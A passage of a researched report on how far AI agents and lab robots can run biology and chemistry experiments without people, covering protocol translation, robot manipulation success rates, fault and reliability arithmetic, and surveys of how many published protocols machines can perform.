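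Google connected its AI agents directly to a liquid handler. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes repeated cycles of designing and testing molecules that produced proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. According to a Chinese news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), the system avoids errors by maintaining a digital twin, a continuously updated software model of the workbench that tracks the robot arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending an instruction to the robot, the software checks for problems such as a collision, the wrong type of container or an attempt to draw liquid from an empty well.

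These checks cover the robot's movements but not the interpretation of the results. In a search for molecules that bind myoglobin, a muscle protein, Google's system at first seemed to have found a better design, but control experiments showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. The robot moved the liquids, while researchers reviewed the designs, checked the plans and supervised the runs.

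AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives its agents more choice of method. It coordinates more than 20 types of instrument, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong's AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026). *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that the team described in ordinary language what each instrument can do and gave all the instruments a common code interface. Separate agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the protocol, write the code, run the instruments and revise the plan after seeing the results.

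In one test, AutoDNA looked for a cancer-related mutation in a DNA sample and confirmed an earlier clinical test result, according to InternetUA's *У Китаї створили лабораторію, якою керує штучний інтелект* (2026). In another, it stored a sentence in DNA and read it back. Encoding the text, making, storing and sequencing the DNA, and decoding the result took 11,382 hardware operations.

Machines handled the samples during AutoDNA's experiments, but people built the laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results, according to *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026). All the demonstrations used DNA or related molecules, and none involved handling cells or animals. AutoDNA is better evidence than the Ginkgo experiment that agents can put together a method, though only from operations the team had prepared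 for them.

### From a written protocol to machine instructions

Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, handled the job of turning a written protocol into robot commands. The job is difficult because scientists write protocols for other scientists, who can fill in missing steps, notice errors and use skills that the text does not describe. The invented instructions below show the problem.

| Written instruction | What an experienced scientist does | What a machine needs |
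|---|---|---|
| "Add 10 microlitres of enzyme" | Thaws the tube on ice, opens it and pipettes the thick liquid slowly | A thawed, open tube in a known position, and a suitable pipetting speed |
| "Make up to 50 microlitres with water", when the other ingredients already total 52 | Notices the mistake and adjusts the recipe | A rule that adds up the volumes, and a decision about what to change |
| "Remove the liquid without disturbing the pellet" | Tilts the tube, watches the solid at the bottom and stops in time | The right depth and speed for the tip, and a way to detect whether the solid has moved |

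A language model can often fill in a value missing from a protocol because it has learned from many similar ones, but the typical value may be wrong for a particular instrument or sample. Simple rules can catch arithmetic errors if someone has written them. A physical step such as removing liquid is harder, because even a perfect description does not give a robot the ability to do it. King lists tacit experimental understanding among the areas in which people are still better than AI. Software such as LabCompiler can assign a step to a person when no machine is suitable.

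*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) argues that a single language model cannot guarantee that its instructions will run. It recommends having the model interpret the text and a fixed set of rules convert that interpretation into commands that the equipment accepts. Ginkgo's schema works on a similar principle.

Anthropic released its Model Hardware Standard, a proposed general way to connect agents to instruments, as a research preview in August (Forlini, 2026). The company says researchers at the drug company Genentech used the standard to automate a common protein measurement with a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, the agent in the four published pilots produces a fixed script, which then runs without it. People can inspect a fixed script before it runs, and it should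 issue the same commands each time, but it cannot respond to a problem that its writer did not foresee.

A model also needs information about what equipment the laboratory has. Researchers at Stanford told The Stanford Daily that their agents lacked this information, so the bench scientists had to interpret the agents' suggestions (*Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*). In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) addressed this problem by giving an agent a full list of the laboratory's devices and the tasks they could perform. Software checked each protocol and returned any errors for the agent to correct.

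Their agent produced a correct protocol on the first attempt in 97 per cent of 65 trials. In one failed trial, it planned to mix colours without first fetching a beaker. All the trials started from short requests to mix colours in a simulated laboratory, so they did not test whether the agent could follow someone else's flawed instructions or handle real liquids.

*LabEvolver* (2026) presents a different way to handle details missing from the text. Its system checks the state of the laboratory while a robot works and stores lessons from physical runs for later use. Such a system could learn that a certain liquid needs slower pipetting, provided it can detect when a transfer has gone wrong.

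## Bench tasks and faults that still need a person

Better software alone would not eliminate the need for people in a laboratory. Robots handle some materials and equipment badly even with perfect instructions. Machines also jam and make mistakes that nobody sees, and someone has to restock, clean and repair them.

A trained person can do most bench tasks with the same two hands, and no robot yet has that range.

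### What makes a bench task hard for a robot

Robots work best when every object has the same shape and sits in the same place, but living tissue varies in both. To remove an organ from a mouse, a scientist has to find it, hold it without crushing it, and cut along a boundary that differs slightly in every animal. On the seven-level scale in *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory*, dissecting with a scalpel ranks only one level above working with no tools. The laboratory success rates below all come from tests with glassware, tubes and instruments, so they don't show how well robots handle tissue or animals.

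Tissue that grows in a dish is easier to automate. AZoRobotics' *Scaling Human Organoid Models Through Automated Laboratory Workflows and New Methodologies* (2026) reports that two suppliers have validated an automated workflow for human intestinal organoids, which are small clumps of cells that imitate part of an organ. This is a vendor's claim, since the suppliers sell the machine and the growth medium, but machines already grow cells in standard containers.

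A suitable tool can also remove the need for a delicate touch. *OSCAR* (Pivin, Champie and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for biology laboratories that cost about $35,000 to build. The arm spreads bacteria over soft agar jelly with a steel spreader that moves freely in its holder, so only the spreader's own weight presses on the jelly and the arm cannot dig into it.

Powders clump, stick and pour unevenly. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LabDex*, trained a physical robot hand to tip salt from a small weighing funnel into a flask, which takes a person a few seconds. The best of three models succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts. *Labimus* (2026), a simulated benchmark for humanoid robots in chemistry laboratories, separates completing the task from getting a valid result, because a robot can put powder on the balance pan and still miss the mass the protocol allows. Liu, Yang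 and colleagues (2026), in *Labference*, show recordings of a physical robot succeeding and failing at weighing, but their measured results come from a simulated version of the task. Purpose-built dispensers like A-Lab's are a better choice for now.

Work inside a glovebox is awkward even for people. The Argonne team had to change its measurement to avoid filling tubes through the gloves. *Rise of the Robochemist* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Schlenkputer, which runs air-sensitive reactions without a glovebox. It uses customised glassware on a Schlenk line, a set of glass pipes that supplies vacuum and inert gas. In both cases, engineers redesigned the work to avoid using the gloves, and the resulting system suits only one family of experiments.

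Laboratory equipment has buttons, lids, screw caps and touchscreens because manufacturers expect people, not robots, to use it. A-Lab's fake finger solved this problem for one machine. Sisson presents it as a sign of how often the laboratory needed things that suppliers did not sell. OSCAR's more general version is a stylus that its arm picks up to press buttons and program a touchscreen. The team first had to record the position of everything on the screen.

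Pivin and colleagues also found it impractical for OSCAR's arm to use an ordinary hand-held pipette, so they built an electronic one. The arm cannot open small tubes either, so a person opens them all before the run. *DexBioLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands in biology laboratories, tests whether a robot can use a tool for its purpose, because picking it up and moving it is much easier.

Some tasks depend on judgement by eye or touch. A chemist evaporating a solution can stop when the first crystals appear. Zhu and colleagues list the start of crystallisation, along with boiling and condensation, among the changes that are obvious to people but hard for robots to detect. Machines do better when engineers can define in advance what to look for. OSCAR's camera finds bacterial colonies on a plate, and the arm can pick ones about a millimetre across. A force sensor detects the bottom of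 a well so that the arm can draw up a microlitre of liquid without jamming the tip. A person at the bench would also notice if a solution turned an odd colour, but neither ability would help OSCAR detect that.

### General-purpose robots at the bench

Engineers program most laboratory robots to repeat fixed movements. A vision-language-action model instead takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the 200 ml beaker" and outputs the arm's next movements. It learns from demonstrations, which people often record by steering the robot remotely. With a reliable model, a robot could use ordinary equipment, so a laboratory would not need a special machine or holder for each task.

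Tang and colleagues tested three robot-control models on a physical arm with a multi-fingered hand. They gave each model 200 demonstrations of every task and then 50 attempts at it. The best model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in an average of 57 per cent of attempts across 26 single skills. It lifted a 200 ml beaker every time but a test tube in only 6 per cent of attempts. When the team placed a smaller, similar beaker near the 200 ml one, the model failed every attempt.

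Sequences were much harder than single skills. When π0.5 started with a beaker already in its hand, it put the beaker down in 96 per cent of attempts. When it had to lift the beaker, pour out the water and put the beaker back, it lifted it in 31 of 50 attempts, poured in 16 and never put the beaker back. The longest test was a seven-step procedure for adding salt to a flask through a funnel. No model finished it, and only one of π0.5's 50 attempts got past the second step.

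Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabVLA*, report much better results from another physical robot. Their own model completed 86.5 per cent of its attempts at short tasks, each combining two to four skills, on a tidy bench with objects in familiar positions. This fell to 74 per cent with clutter and new positions. The familiar positions varied only within a square five centimetres across, far less than they would on a working bench.

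They also tested π0.5, which scored 85 per cent on the tidy bench. It succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts to place a vessel on a magnetic stirrer and switch the stirrer on. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the same model switched on a heater in only 12 per cent of attempts, which they suggest may be due to the lack of touch sensing. The two studies used different equipment and training data, so a success rate from one laboratory is a poor guide to how a robot would do in another, even for an action as simple as pressing a button.

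Simulated tests are cheaper to run than physical ones, but not always easier. Ren and colleagues' model poured liquid successfully in 43 per cent of simulated attempts and 86 per cent of physical ones, though the setups differed. In Liu, Jin and colleagues' *Pipette* (2026), a simulated benchmark of 12 biology tasks, the best model averaged 72 per cent. It opened a centrifuge lid in 99 per cent of attempts but placed a tube on a balance in only 27 per cent. The simulated robots often knocked the tube over before the gripper closed, or released it at the wrong angle.

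General-purpose language models can also control robots without training on the task. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated and physical robots, with three attempts at each task. The model succeeded less often as the tasks became harder, and it never succeeded at the hardest of the three levels, either in simulation or on physical robots.

*ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared knowing how to do a task with physically doing it. Five models attempted 40 ordinary computer tasks, such as editing a document. Each completed between 31 and 39 when it controlled the computer through software. When the models had to use a simulated robot to press the keys and push the mouse, the best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 28, and two completed none. The robots missed keys, pressed the wrong ones or hit something with another part of the arm. An AI that needs to run an instrument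 with a computer attached would do far better to control the computer directly.

The model was also slow. A full attempt of 100 moves took two to five hours, mostly because of the time it needed to work out each move. The simulator paused the experiment during that time, but a reaction in a real flask would have continued.

Robots do better in some settings outside laboratories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports tests of language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

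| Test | Model | Physical or simulated | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 single skills with glassware and a heater | π0.5 | Physical | 57% |
| Seven-step salt procedure | π0.5 | Physical | 0% |
| Short laboratory tasks, tidy bench | LabVLA | Physical | 86.5% |
| The same tasks, clutter and new positions | LabVLA | Physical | 74% |
| Six laboratory tasks | LabVLA | Simulated | 71% |
| 12 biology tasks | SmolVLA | Simulated | 72% |
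| 40 computer tasks with keyboard and mouse | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated | 70% |
| Ten humanoid tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated | 61% |
| Packing car parts | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Physical | 96% |

Even a 96 per cent success rate per step would be too low for most experiments. At that rate, a robot would complete a 30-step protocol in only 29 per cent of attempts (0.96³⁰), assuming each step succeeds or fails independently. With the same 96 per cent rate, Liverpool's mobile robot would have failed about 260 of its 6,500 manipulations. It was much more reliable than that because its builders had fixed almost everything about the task in advance.

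If the robot in the 30-step example noticed every failure and could retry each failed step once, its chance of finishing would rise from 29 to 95 per cent. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) describes a system that works this way, on a robot whose hardware costs only $800 to $850. A vision model checks the scene before and after each step, and the system can then repeat the step or call for a person. But this depends on accurate checks, and glare and clear plastic tubes make them less reliable. A retry is also useless if the first attempt spilled the sample.

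Some robots have already completed longer tasks. OSCAR carried out three DNA-assembly protocols with about ten minutes of operation without human help, although people put the plates in the incubator, photographed the gels and purified the DNA. According to ifeng's *具身智能进入实验室* (2026), the Chinese company Yuanluo Technology says its robot performed a whole cell-toxicity test by recombining skills it already had, without new development for that protocol. The company also says the robot can work for several hours at a time. This is close to what a general-purpose laboratory robot would need to do, but the article gives no success rate and its only source is the company.

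### Faults that stop a run

A robot that can do every step may still get stuck. Sisson reports that at A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder supply halts overnight work, and the robots cannot always reset themselves. A graduate student then gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

If someone fixes a fault remotely using the lab's cameras and controls, the run still counts as unattended, because nobody has touched the samples or equipment. An AI with the same access might be able to make some of these repairs. Zhu and colleagues recommend going further and letting a chemist steer the robot remotely when it gets stuck, which would also produce recordings for training better models. Someone would still have to come in to wipe up a spill that the robot could not reach.

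The chance of a long run finishing untouched is lower than it might seem. If stops happen at random, once every m hours on average, the chance that a run of t hours has none is

P = e^(−t/m)

The formula is exponential because a run must get through every hour without a stop, and the chances for each hour multiply. With one stop every 24 hours on average, a 72-hour run has a chance of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, of finishing without a stop, so about 19 in 20 such runs would need help. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

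| Average time between stops | 8-hour night | 72-hour run | Eight-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 72% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 3 days | 89% | 37% | 7% |
| 10 days | 97% | 74% | 45% |
| 58 days | 99% | 95% | 87% |

A laboratory that stops once a day on average can run through most nights but very few long weekends. To finish 95 per cent of 72-hour runs, it would need to average about 58 days between stops.

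The more instruments a protocol needs, the harder it is to leave unattended, even if each instrument is quite reliable. If a laboratory has 70 instruments, about the number Ginkgo reported at launch, and each stops once every 70 days on average, about one stops each day. A protocol that uses ten of them would be interrupted about once a week, and a 72-hour run would finish without intervention about 65 per cent of the time.

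Remote repairs make a long run more likely to finish without anyone coming in. Suppose a laboratory stops once a day on average, but staff can clear four out of five stops remotely. Someone then has to come in once every five days on average, and the chance of finishing a 72-hour run without a visit rises from 5 to 55 per cent.

Real stops are not completely random. Software can predict when a reagent will run out, so larger supplies or better planning would prevent many of those stops. Jams probably come in clusters, since a bent rack will keep jamming until someone replaces it. A new protocol is likely to fail more often in its first few runs than after a month of corrections. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how reliable a laboratory has to be.

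The harm from a stoppage depends on the sample. A dry powder can usually sit in its cup until morning, but living cells may die, and an enzyme reaction that should last ten minutes may continue for eight hours.

### Faults that spoil data without stopping anything

A jam alerts staff to a problem, but a liquid handler that draws up an air bubble or leaves half the liquid in the tip may carry on and report a successful run. *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* warns that a machine can repeat a dispensing error across many thousands of samples before anyone notices. Two machines running the same protocol can also differ slightly, and this variation may be harder to see than a person's inconsistent pipetting. In a self-driving laboratory, the software then uses the bad results to choose the next experiments.

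Liquid handlers from Hamilton and Tecan, which cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000, monitor pressure while they pipette and can detect transfers that look abnormal (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026, *AEGIS*). The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot that is common in academic self-driving laboratories, has no pressure sensors for this. Setty and colleagues built a monitoring system for it from a webcam, a laptop and AI models.

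In the first part of AEGIS, a language model checks the robot's code against 22 rules before the run. One rule requires a fresh tip between a DNA sample and a control that should contain no DNA. Breaking it would not cause an error message, but it could make the control useless. All five models the team tried found all 13 planted mistakes. They also found real tip-reuse errors in two published Opentrons tutorials, which the team had included as examples of correct code.

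Physical faults were harder to catch. The webcam photographs the pipette tip at four points in each transfer, and software compares the pictures with those of normal transfers. In a test on recorded images, the software caught 23 of 36 planted faults but only one of six air bubbles. It also raised false alarms for six of the ten normal transfers. So many false alarms would constantly stop the robot, so in live use a second AI model checks the flagged pictures and decides whether to pause.

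| Planted fault in the live test | Caught with the standard settings | Caught when the second model checked every well |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 | Not run separately |
| Red dye, too little dispensed | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Yellow dye, too little dispensed | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Red dye, none drawn up | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Water, too little dispensed | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Five attempts are too few for precise rates, but the failure with water is serious because many laboratory solutions are just as clear. Setty and colleagues attribute it to the camera, which cannot resolve a transparent liquid in a transparent tip, and suggest adding a view of the plate from above. Pressure sensors don't depend on colour, so they reduce the problem for laboratories that can afford them, but they would not reveal that someone had filled the tube with the wrong reagent.

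Repeating each measurement catches only some pipetting faults. If one transfer in a hundred fails at random, about four wells on a 384-well plate will be wrong, and comparing them with their replicates will usually reveal the errors. But if one pipette channel always delivers too little, and all the replicates of a sample use that channel, they will agree and all be wrong. Samples with known values can reveal this fault if the same channel handles some of them.

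Better monitoring can also make a laboratory harder to leave unattended. When AEGIS confirms a fault, it pauses the robot and notifies the operator, which takes about 13 seconds. This makes the data safer but stops the run. If a laboratory had one obvious stop and one hidden fault every 24 hours on average, a perfect monitor that paused for both would cut the chance of a 72-hour run without human intervention from 5 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. To keep running unattended, the laboratory would need machines that can also correct the fault, for instance by discarding the well and repeating the transfer.

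### Restocking, cleaning, calibration and repair

Even a robot that performed every protocol step perfectly would use up supplies. A liquid handler that uses a fresh tip for each of 1,000 daily transfers empties more than ten racks of 96 tips a day. If it holds five racks, someone or something has to refill it twice a day, and also remove the waste. For OSCAR, people also divide the reagents into a plate, fill an insulated support with ice and put each piece of equipment in its holder.

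General-purpose robots could do some of this work fairly soon. Boxes of tips have regular shapes and go in known places, so loading them is more like packing car parts than dissection. Preparing the contents of the boxes and bottles is harder, as the Argonne team found.

Cleaning is easiest to automate when the dirty object is always the same. OSCAR sterilises its spreader by dipping it in ethanol for 30 seconds, and Liverpool's process-chemistry robot cleans its own reactor. Mixed glassware is harder. In 2020, *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* gave glass washing as its example of totally manual work. Many laboratories avoid washing by using disposable plastic, but this adds restocking and waste.

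Calibration keeps the machine's recorded positions and dispensed volumes accurate. OSCAR has to position a pipette tip to within half a millimetre. Pivin and colleagues report that a reliable calibration by trial and error can take a few hours, and longer for a beginner. Someone also has to measure each new instrument's shape and button positions before the arm can use it, unless another laboratory has already shared a model of it.

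Software can find some of these faults. AEGIS's scores for normal transfers can double from one session to the next as lighting and camera conditions change, so it recalibrates at the start of each run using the first six wells, which it assumes are normal. If a fault affects most of those wells, the software will learn to treat the fault as normal, and a person will have to find it another way.

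Repair is probably the hardest of these jobs to automate because the faults vary so much. A technician might have to open a panel, find a worn belt by its sound, order a replacement and fit it in a space designed for human fingers. None of the laboratory tests in the table of robot results involves repairing an instrument. Zhu and colleagues note that conventional automated systems need constant supervision and maintenance by trained specialists, who are harder to find than people who can load pipette tips.

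Running machines for longer also increases upkeep. An instrument that goes from running 40 hours a week to all 168 uses pipette tips about four times as fast, and parts that wear with use need replacing about four times as often. Maintaining 20 instruments is a full-time job if each needs two hours of cleaning, calibration and repair a week. Automating another protocol step usually adds another machine to maintain.

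## What share of real protocols can run without human hands

Published figures for how much laboratory work machines can do range from 89 per cent to almost nothing, partly because they answer different questions.

In the example of the drug and the gene, a biologist could ask whether a laboratory offers the right methods, mainly cell culture and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a stretch of DNA many times. Real-time PCR produces the fluorescent signal that shows how much RNA the cells contained. The biologist could also ask what share of the protocol's steps the machines can do, including awkward ones such as uncapping tubes. Running the whole protocol, from frozen cells to final measurement, is harder for machines. Harder still is the whole research project, which might also involve measuring the protein that the gene encodes, testing the drug in mice and finding out why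 an experiment failed.

### From steps to whole protocols

Suppose that a suitable machine exists for each step with probability p, and that the steps are independent. The chance that machines can do all n steps is then pⁿ.

| Chance that a machine can do each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Machines would have to cover nearly 97 per cent of steps before they could do half of all 20-step protocols. Here, p is the chance that a suitable machine exists for a step, whereas in the earlier 30-step example it was the chance that the machine succeeds. A protocol can run unattended only if every step has a suitable machine and all the machines work.

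Real steps are not independent, and this can greatly change the result. Suppose half of all 20-step protocols use standard plates, and machines can do 99 per cent of their steps. The other half involve animals or unusual containers, and machines can do only 81 per cent. Machines can still do 90 per cent of steps on average, but they could complete about 42 per cent of the protocols instead of 12 per cent, because the manual steps are concentrated in the difficult half.

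Manual steps can also be spread evenly. If every 20-step protocol needs a person for exactly two steps, machines again cover 90 per cent of the steps but cannot complete any of the protocols. So if we know only that machines can do 90 per cent of steps, the share of 20-step protocols they can complete could be anything from 0 to 90 per cent. At 99 per cent of steps, the range narrows to between 80 and 99 per cent, because there is only one manual step for every five protocols.

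A study in mice needs people for several steps because robots handle animals badly. Other manual steps recur in nearly every protocol. Emerald's staff, for example, unpack every parcel of samples and load most instruments, whatever the experiment. Automating a step that so many protocols share could make many of them fully automatic at once.

### The 2017 survey of published papers

In *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research*, Groth and Cox (2017) tried to measure how much of published biology the early cloud laboratories could support. They collected 1,628 open-access papers from 143 journals in fields such as biochemistry, genetics and cell biology, leaving out journals that mainly published reviews, clinical studies or new methods.

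A March 2017 survey of the websites of Transcriptic and Emerald found 107 methods, including some that the companies said would be available soon. Of these, 74 had matches in Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a standard vocabulary for medical literature that has 1,036 terms for investigative techniques.

Two text-mining programs, SoDA and MetaMap, searched the papers for every technique in the vocabulary, whether or not a cloud laboratory offered it. Groth and Cox then calculated the share of each paper's detected methods that the two companies supported.

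| Share of papers in which the companies supported | SoDA | MetaMap |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detected method | 86% | 89% |
| At least half | 56% | 11% |
| At least three-quarters | 15% | 0.2% |
| All of them | 3% | Under 0.05% |

Three per cent is about 49 papers, while 0.05 per cent is less than one paper, so MetaMap apparently found none at all.

PCR alone appeared in more than 40 per cent of the papers, enough to put those papers in the top row of the table.

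*Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* cites this survey for its 89 per cent figure but treats the matches as manual protocols. The survey does not support this, because Groth and Cox searched for method names and did not check whether the scientists had done the work by hand. Centrifugation, which nobody does by hand, was one of the most common matches.

### Why the two programs disagree

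SoDA and MetaMap found similar numbers of supported methods, averaging 3.8 and 4.6 per paper. But in most papers, SoDA found two to four unsupported methods, while MetaMap found seven to ten. A paper with even one unsupported method doesn't count as fully covered, so MetaMap's longer lists made full coverage almost impossible.

Many of the extra terms were not really laboratory methods. The most common unsupported "method" was "observation", which SoDA found in 695 papers and MetaMap in 1,001. Under MetaMap, that term alone ruled out full coverage for about 61 per cent of the papers, although no laboratory would sell observation as a separate service. "Data collection", "body weight" and "mortality" were also among the ten most common unsupported terms. MetaMap's figure of almost zero therefore reflects the vocabulary more than what robots can do.

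SoDA also made mistakes. It found scanning transmission electron microscopy (STEM), a way of imaging very small structures, in 238 papers, while MetaMap found it in one. SoDA may have matched the "stem" in "stem cell" to the abbreviation. The companies' list included STEM, so the error would have made coverage look better.

Groth and Cox had no set of papers in which experts had marked the methods, so they could not tell which program was more accurate. On other biomedical texts, such programs typically score between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means they find every term and make no false matches.

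### Whether 3 per cent is too low or too high

Groth and Cox believe that 3 per cent is an underestimate, partly because papers often use a general name for a method. The companies offered Western blotting, which detects a particular protein in a sample, but the programs counted the broader term "immunoblotting" as unsupported. They also counted electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, as unsupported because neither company listed it as a separate service. Cloud laboratories have also added methods since 2017. Emerald, for example, now offers mass spectrometry, which was the second most common unsupported method in SoDA's results.

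Other problems make coverage look too high. The text-mining programs could not identify how the methods in a paper fit together, including how material gets from one to the next. Scientists also leave out small steps that any trained reader would know. A paper might mention cell culture and PCR but not the uncapping, balancing and carrying in between, so the programs would find only the two supported methods.

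The survey also treated Transcriptic and Emerald as a single laboratory, so a paper that needed one method from each would count as fully covered, even though someone would have had to ship samples between the companies. A paper would also count as fully covered if PCR was the only method SoDA detected in it, however much other work the paper described.

The most serious problem is that the methods counted as "supported" may not be fully automated. Groth and Cox describe robotic laboratories as places where remotely controlled robots carry out the entire experiment. That was roughly Transcriptic's aim, but Emerald relies on hybrid execution, in which people do some of the work. The survey therefore estimates the share of papers that used only methods a customer could order remotely. Its figure of 3 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of the share that could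 run without human hands.

### What the reviewers objected to

The reviewers' comments and editor's decisions in PeerJ's *Review History* (2017) show how much the results depended on the search method. In the first draft, 62 per cent of papers had at least one supported method. The figure rose to between 86 and 89 per cent after Groth and Cox added a second text-mining program and widened the search. A reviewer also had to ask how many papers contained only supported methods, because the draft did not state this clearly.

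The same reviewer objected that the survey left out the methods with no match in MeSH, about a third of the companies' list, even though a simple word search could have found many of them. The reviewer called the first draft's findings "suggestive rather than conclusive" but was happier with the revised version.

Another reviewer wanted a definition of "automated". The list of supported methods included microscopy, but a machine that takes the pictures does not necessarily analyse them. This reviewer also argued that automating a reliable preparatory method such as PCR would rarely affect a paper's conclusions, and was still dissatisfied after the revision. The point about PCR is a good objection to the paper's argument that robots would make science more reproducible. It matters less for coverage, because a run cannot finish unattended if a person has to do even one routine step.

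### What can be automated and what is on offer

Five years later, Ross King's group made the much stronger claim that it was now possible to fully automate almost any experimental method people can do by hand (Roper, Abdel-Rehim et al., 2022, *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*). They gave Strateos and Emerald as the best-documented examples of such systems.

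The claim doesn't contradict the 2017 survey, because it concerns what engineers could build, while the survey counted what two companies sold. Even if engineers could automate a method, a customer may not be able to order it today, and a single laboratory may not be able to combine it with the other methods in the same protocol.

The group's own experiment, which closely resembled the example of the drug and the gene, shows the difference. Software searched papers on breast cancer and extracted 35,925 statements about how drugs affect genes, and the group selected 74 to test. Two teams then used King's robot Eve to treat breast cancer cells with each drug and measure the gene's activity by real-time PCR. They found significant evidence that 22 of the 74 results could be reproduced in another laboratory.

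Eve's machines dispensed the drugs and cells, washed the cells and moved most of the liquids. But people added the gene-specific reagents by hand, and Roper and colleagues call the experiments "semi-automated" because Eve's hardware and software were limited. The work took about 18 months. Roper and colleagues estimated that testing the remaining statements with more automation would take five years and cost about $10 million.

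They also explain why robots could not repeat the full variety of the original experiments. Published protocols leave out details, and text-mining software could not extract enough of the details that were included for a robot to follow. Existing automation also could not perform a wide enough range of procedures. This limited range is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost any method can be automated, unless the claim means one method at a time, with enough money and engineering.

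The claim is plausible under that reading and matches the view of the automation engineers in *Heuristics for lab robotics*. But by the break-even rule, laboratories have no reason to try automating many methods. A laboratory that has automated a method may still not offer the version a customer needs, as Arias and Taylor found with agarose gels.

King was slightly more cautious in 2026, writing that robots can perform most but not all routine laboratory operations. He argues that the individual components of science can now be automated and that the main problem is integrating them. The coverage arithmetic supports his point about integration, since a laboratory could have a machine for almost every step and still be unable to complete most protocols.

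### How LabCompiler divides protocols between machines and people

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer and more direct measurement. It describes software that turns a written protocol into a plan that splits the work between machines and people. To create a set of correct answers for testing the software, biologists divided 100 protocols into 643 groups of steps and decided who or what should do each one.

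The biologists assigned 376 groups, or 58 per cent, to machines and 267 to people. Each group contains one or more actions that one device can perform in succession, such as adding a liquid and mixing it, so the figure is not exactly a share of unit operations.

Li and colleagues report this split for groups of steps, not for whole protocols. Protocols average 6.4 groups each, so if the groups were independent, machines could run about 3 per cent of protocols in full. The match with SoDA's 3 per cent is probably a coincidence. The true share depends on how the manual groups are distributed across protocols, and could be anything from 0 to about 58 per cent if all the protocols were the same length.

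The 58 per cent also depends on the equipment. The biologists judged each group against 45 devices, but 12 are plate readers and eight are incubators. None does HPLC, mass spectrometry or gel electrophoresis. The devices cover 19 of the 26 types of action the software recognises. A laboratory with a wider range of instruments could automate more of the work.

Some of the 267 human groups may involve little handwork, because they include cases where a person operates or supervises an instrument. But the software treats moving a sample between devices as a handoff, not as a group of steps, so a protocol made up entirely of machine groups could still need someone to carry a plate from the liquid handler to the plate reader.

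LabCompiler automated less than the biologists' plan allowed. It assigned 74.7 per cent of the groups correctly and produced valid code for 63.3 per cent of those meant for machines, so roughly 37 per cent of all the groups ended up with valid code. The best results from language models without LabCompiler were 63.2 per cent for assignment and 50.4 per cent for valid code.

Code counted as "valid" if it respected the device's limits and passed a simulation when one was available, even if it did not do what the protocol intended. Two language models scored how faithfully the code followed the protocol, and LabCompiler averaged 53.8 out of 100, with missing code counted as zero. Li and colleagues did not run the protocols in a real laboratory.

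Better software could raise the 37 per cent towards 58 per cent, and stronger models than GPT-5.6 Sol and the others in the comparison are now available. Going beyond 58 per cent would require more machines or more capable ones.

Protocols can also contain mistakes. Li and colleagues collected 259 faulty protocols written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and asked experts to correct them. The best version of LabCompiler identified the type of error in 76.8 per cent of cases, but its repairs scored only 55.5 out of 100. Because the set included only faulty protocols, the test does not show how common errors are. The results suggest that even a laboratory with all the right machines would sometimes run the wrong experiment if no one checked the protocols.

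### Ginkgo's growing list of protocols

Ginkgo Cloud Lab opened in March 2026 with three certified protocols, although customers could submit others. In its second-quarter results, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported that it was adding protocols every week and had more than 100 robots. The announcement does not include the number of protocols the laboratory could run by then.

The same announcement lists services that Ginkgo expected to add soon, including very small-scale chemistry, multi-step syntheses, and biochemical screens. Drug companies have screened compounds with robots for many years, so screening is another type of work that can be automated but that Ginkgo did not yet offer. The range of services keeps growing, and the microscope from Araceli Biosciences arrived two months later.

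Adding instruments is expensive. Ginkgo Bioworks has begun work on a 97-instrument laboratory for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory at a price of $47 million, or about $485,000 per instrument including the project's other costs. At that rate, the 250 instrument models that Blackburn says a drug company's research department needs would cost about $120 million. The real figure could be very different, because some instruments are cheap and others are hard to put on a cart.

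Even an exact count of Ginkgo's protocols would not show what share of all protocols can run without human hands, because nobody knows how many protocols scientists would like to run. A count of submissions could also overstate the laboratory's range, since it might include the same protocol many times, or 50 slightly different ways of making one protein.

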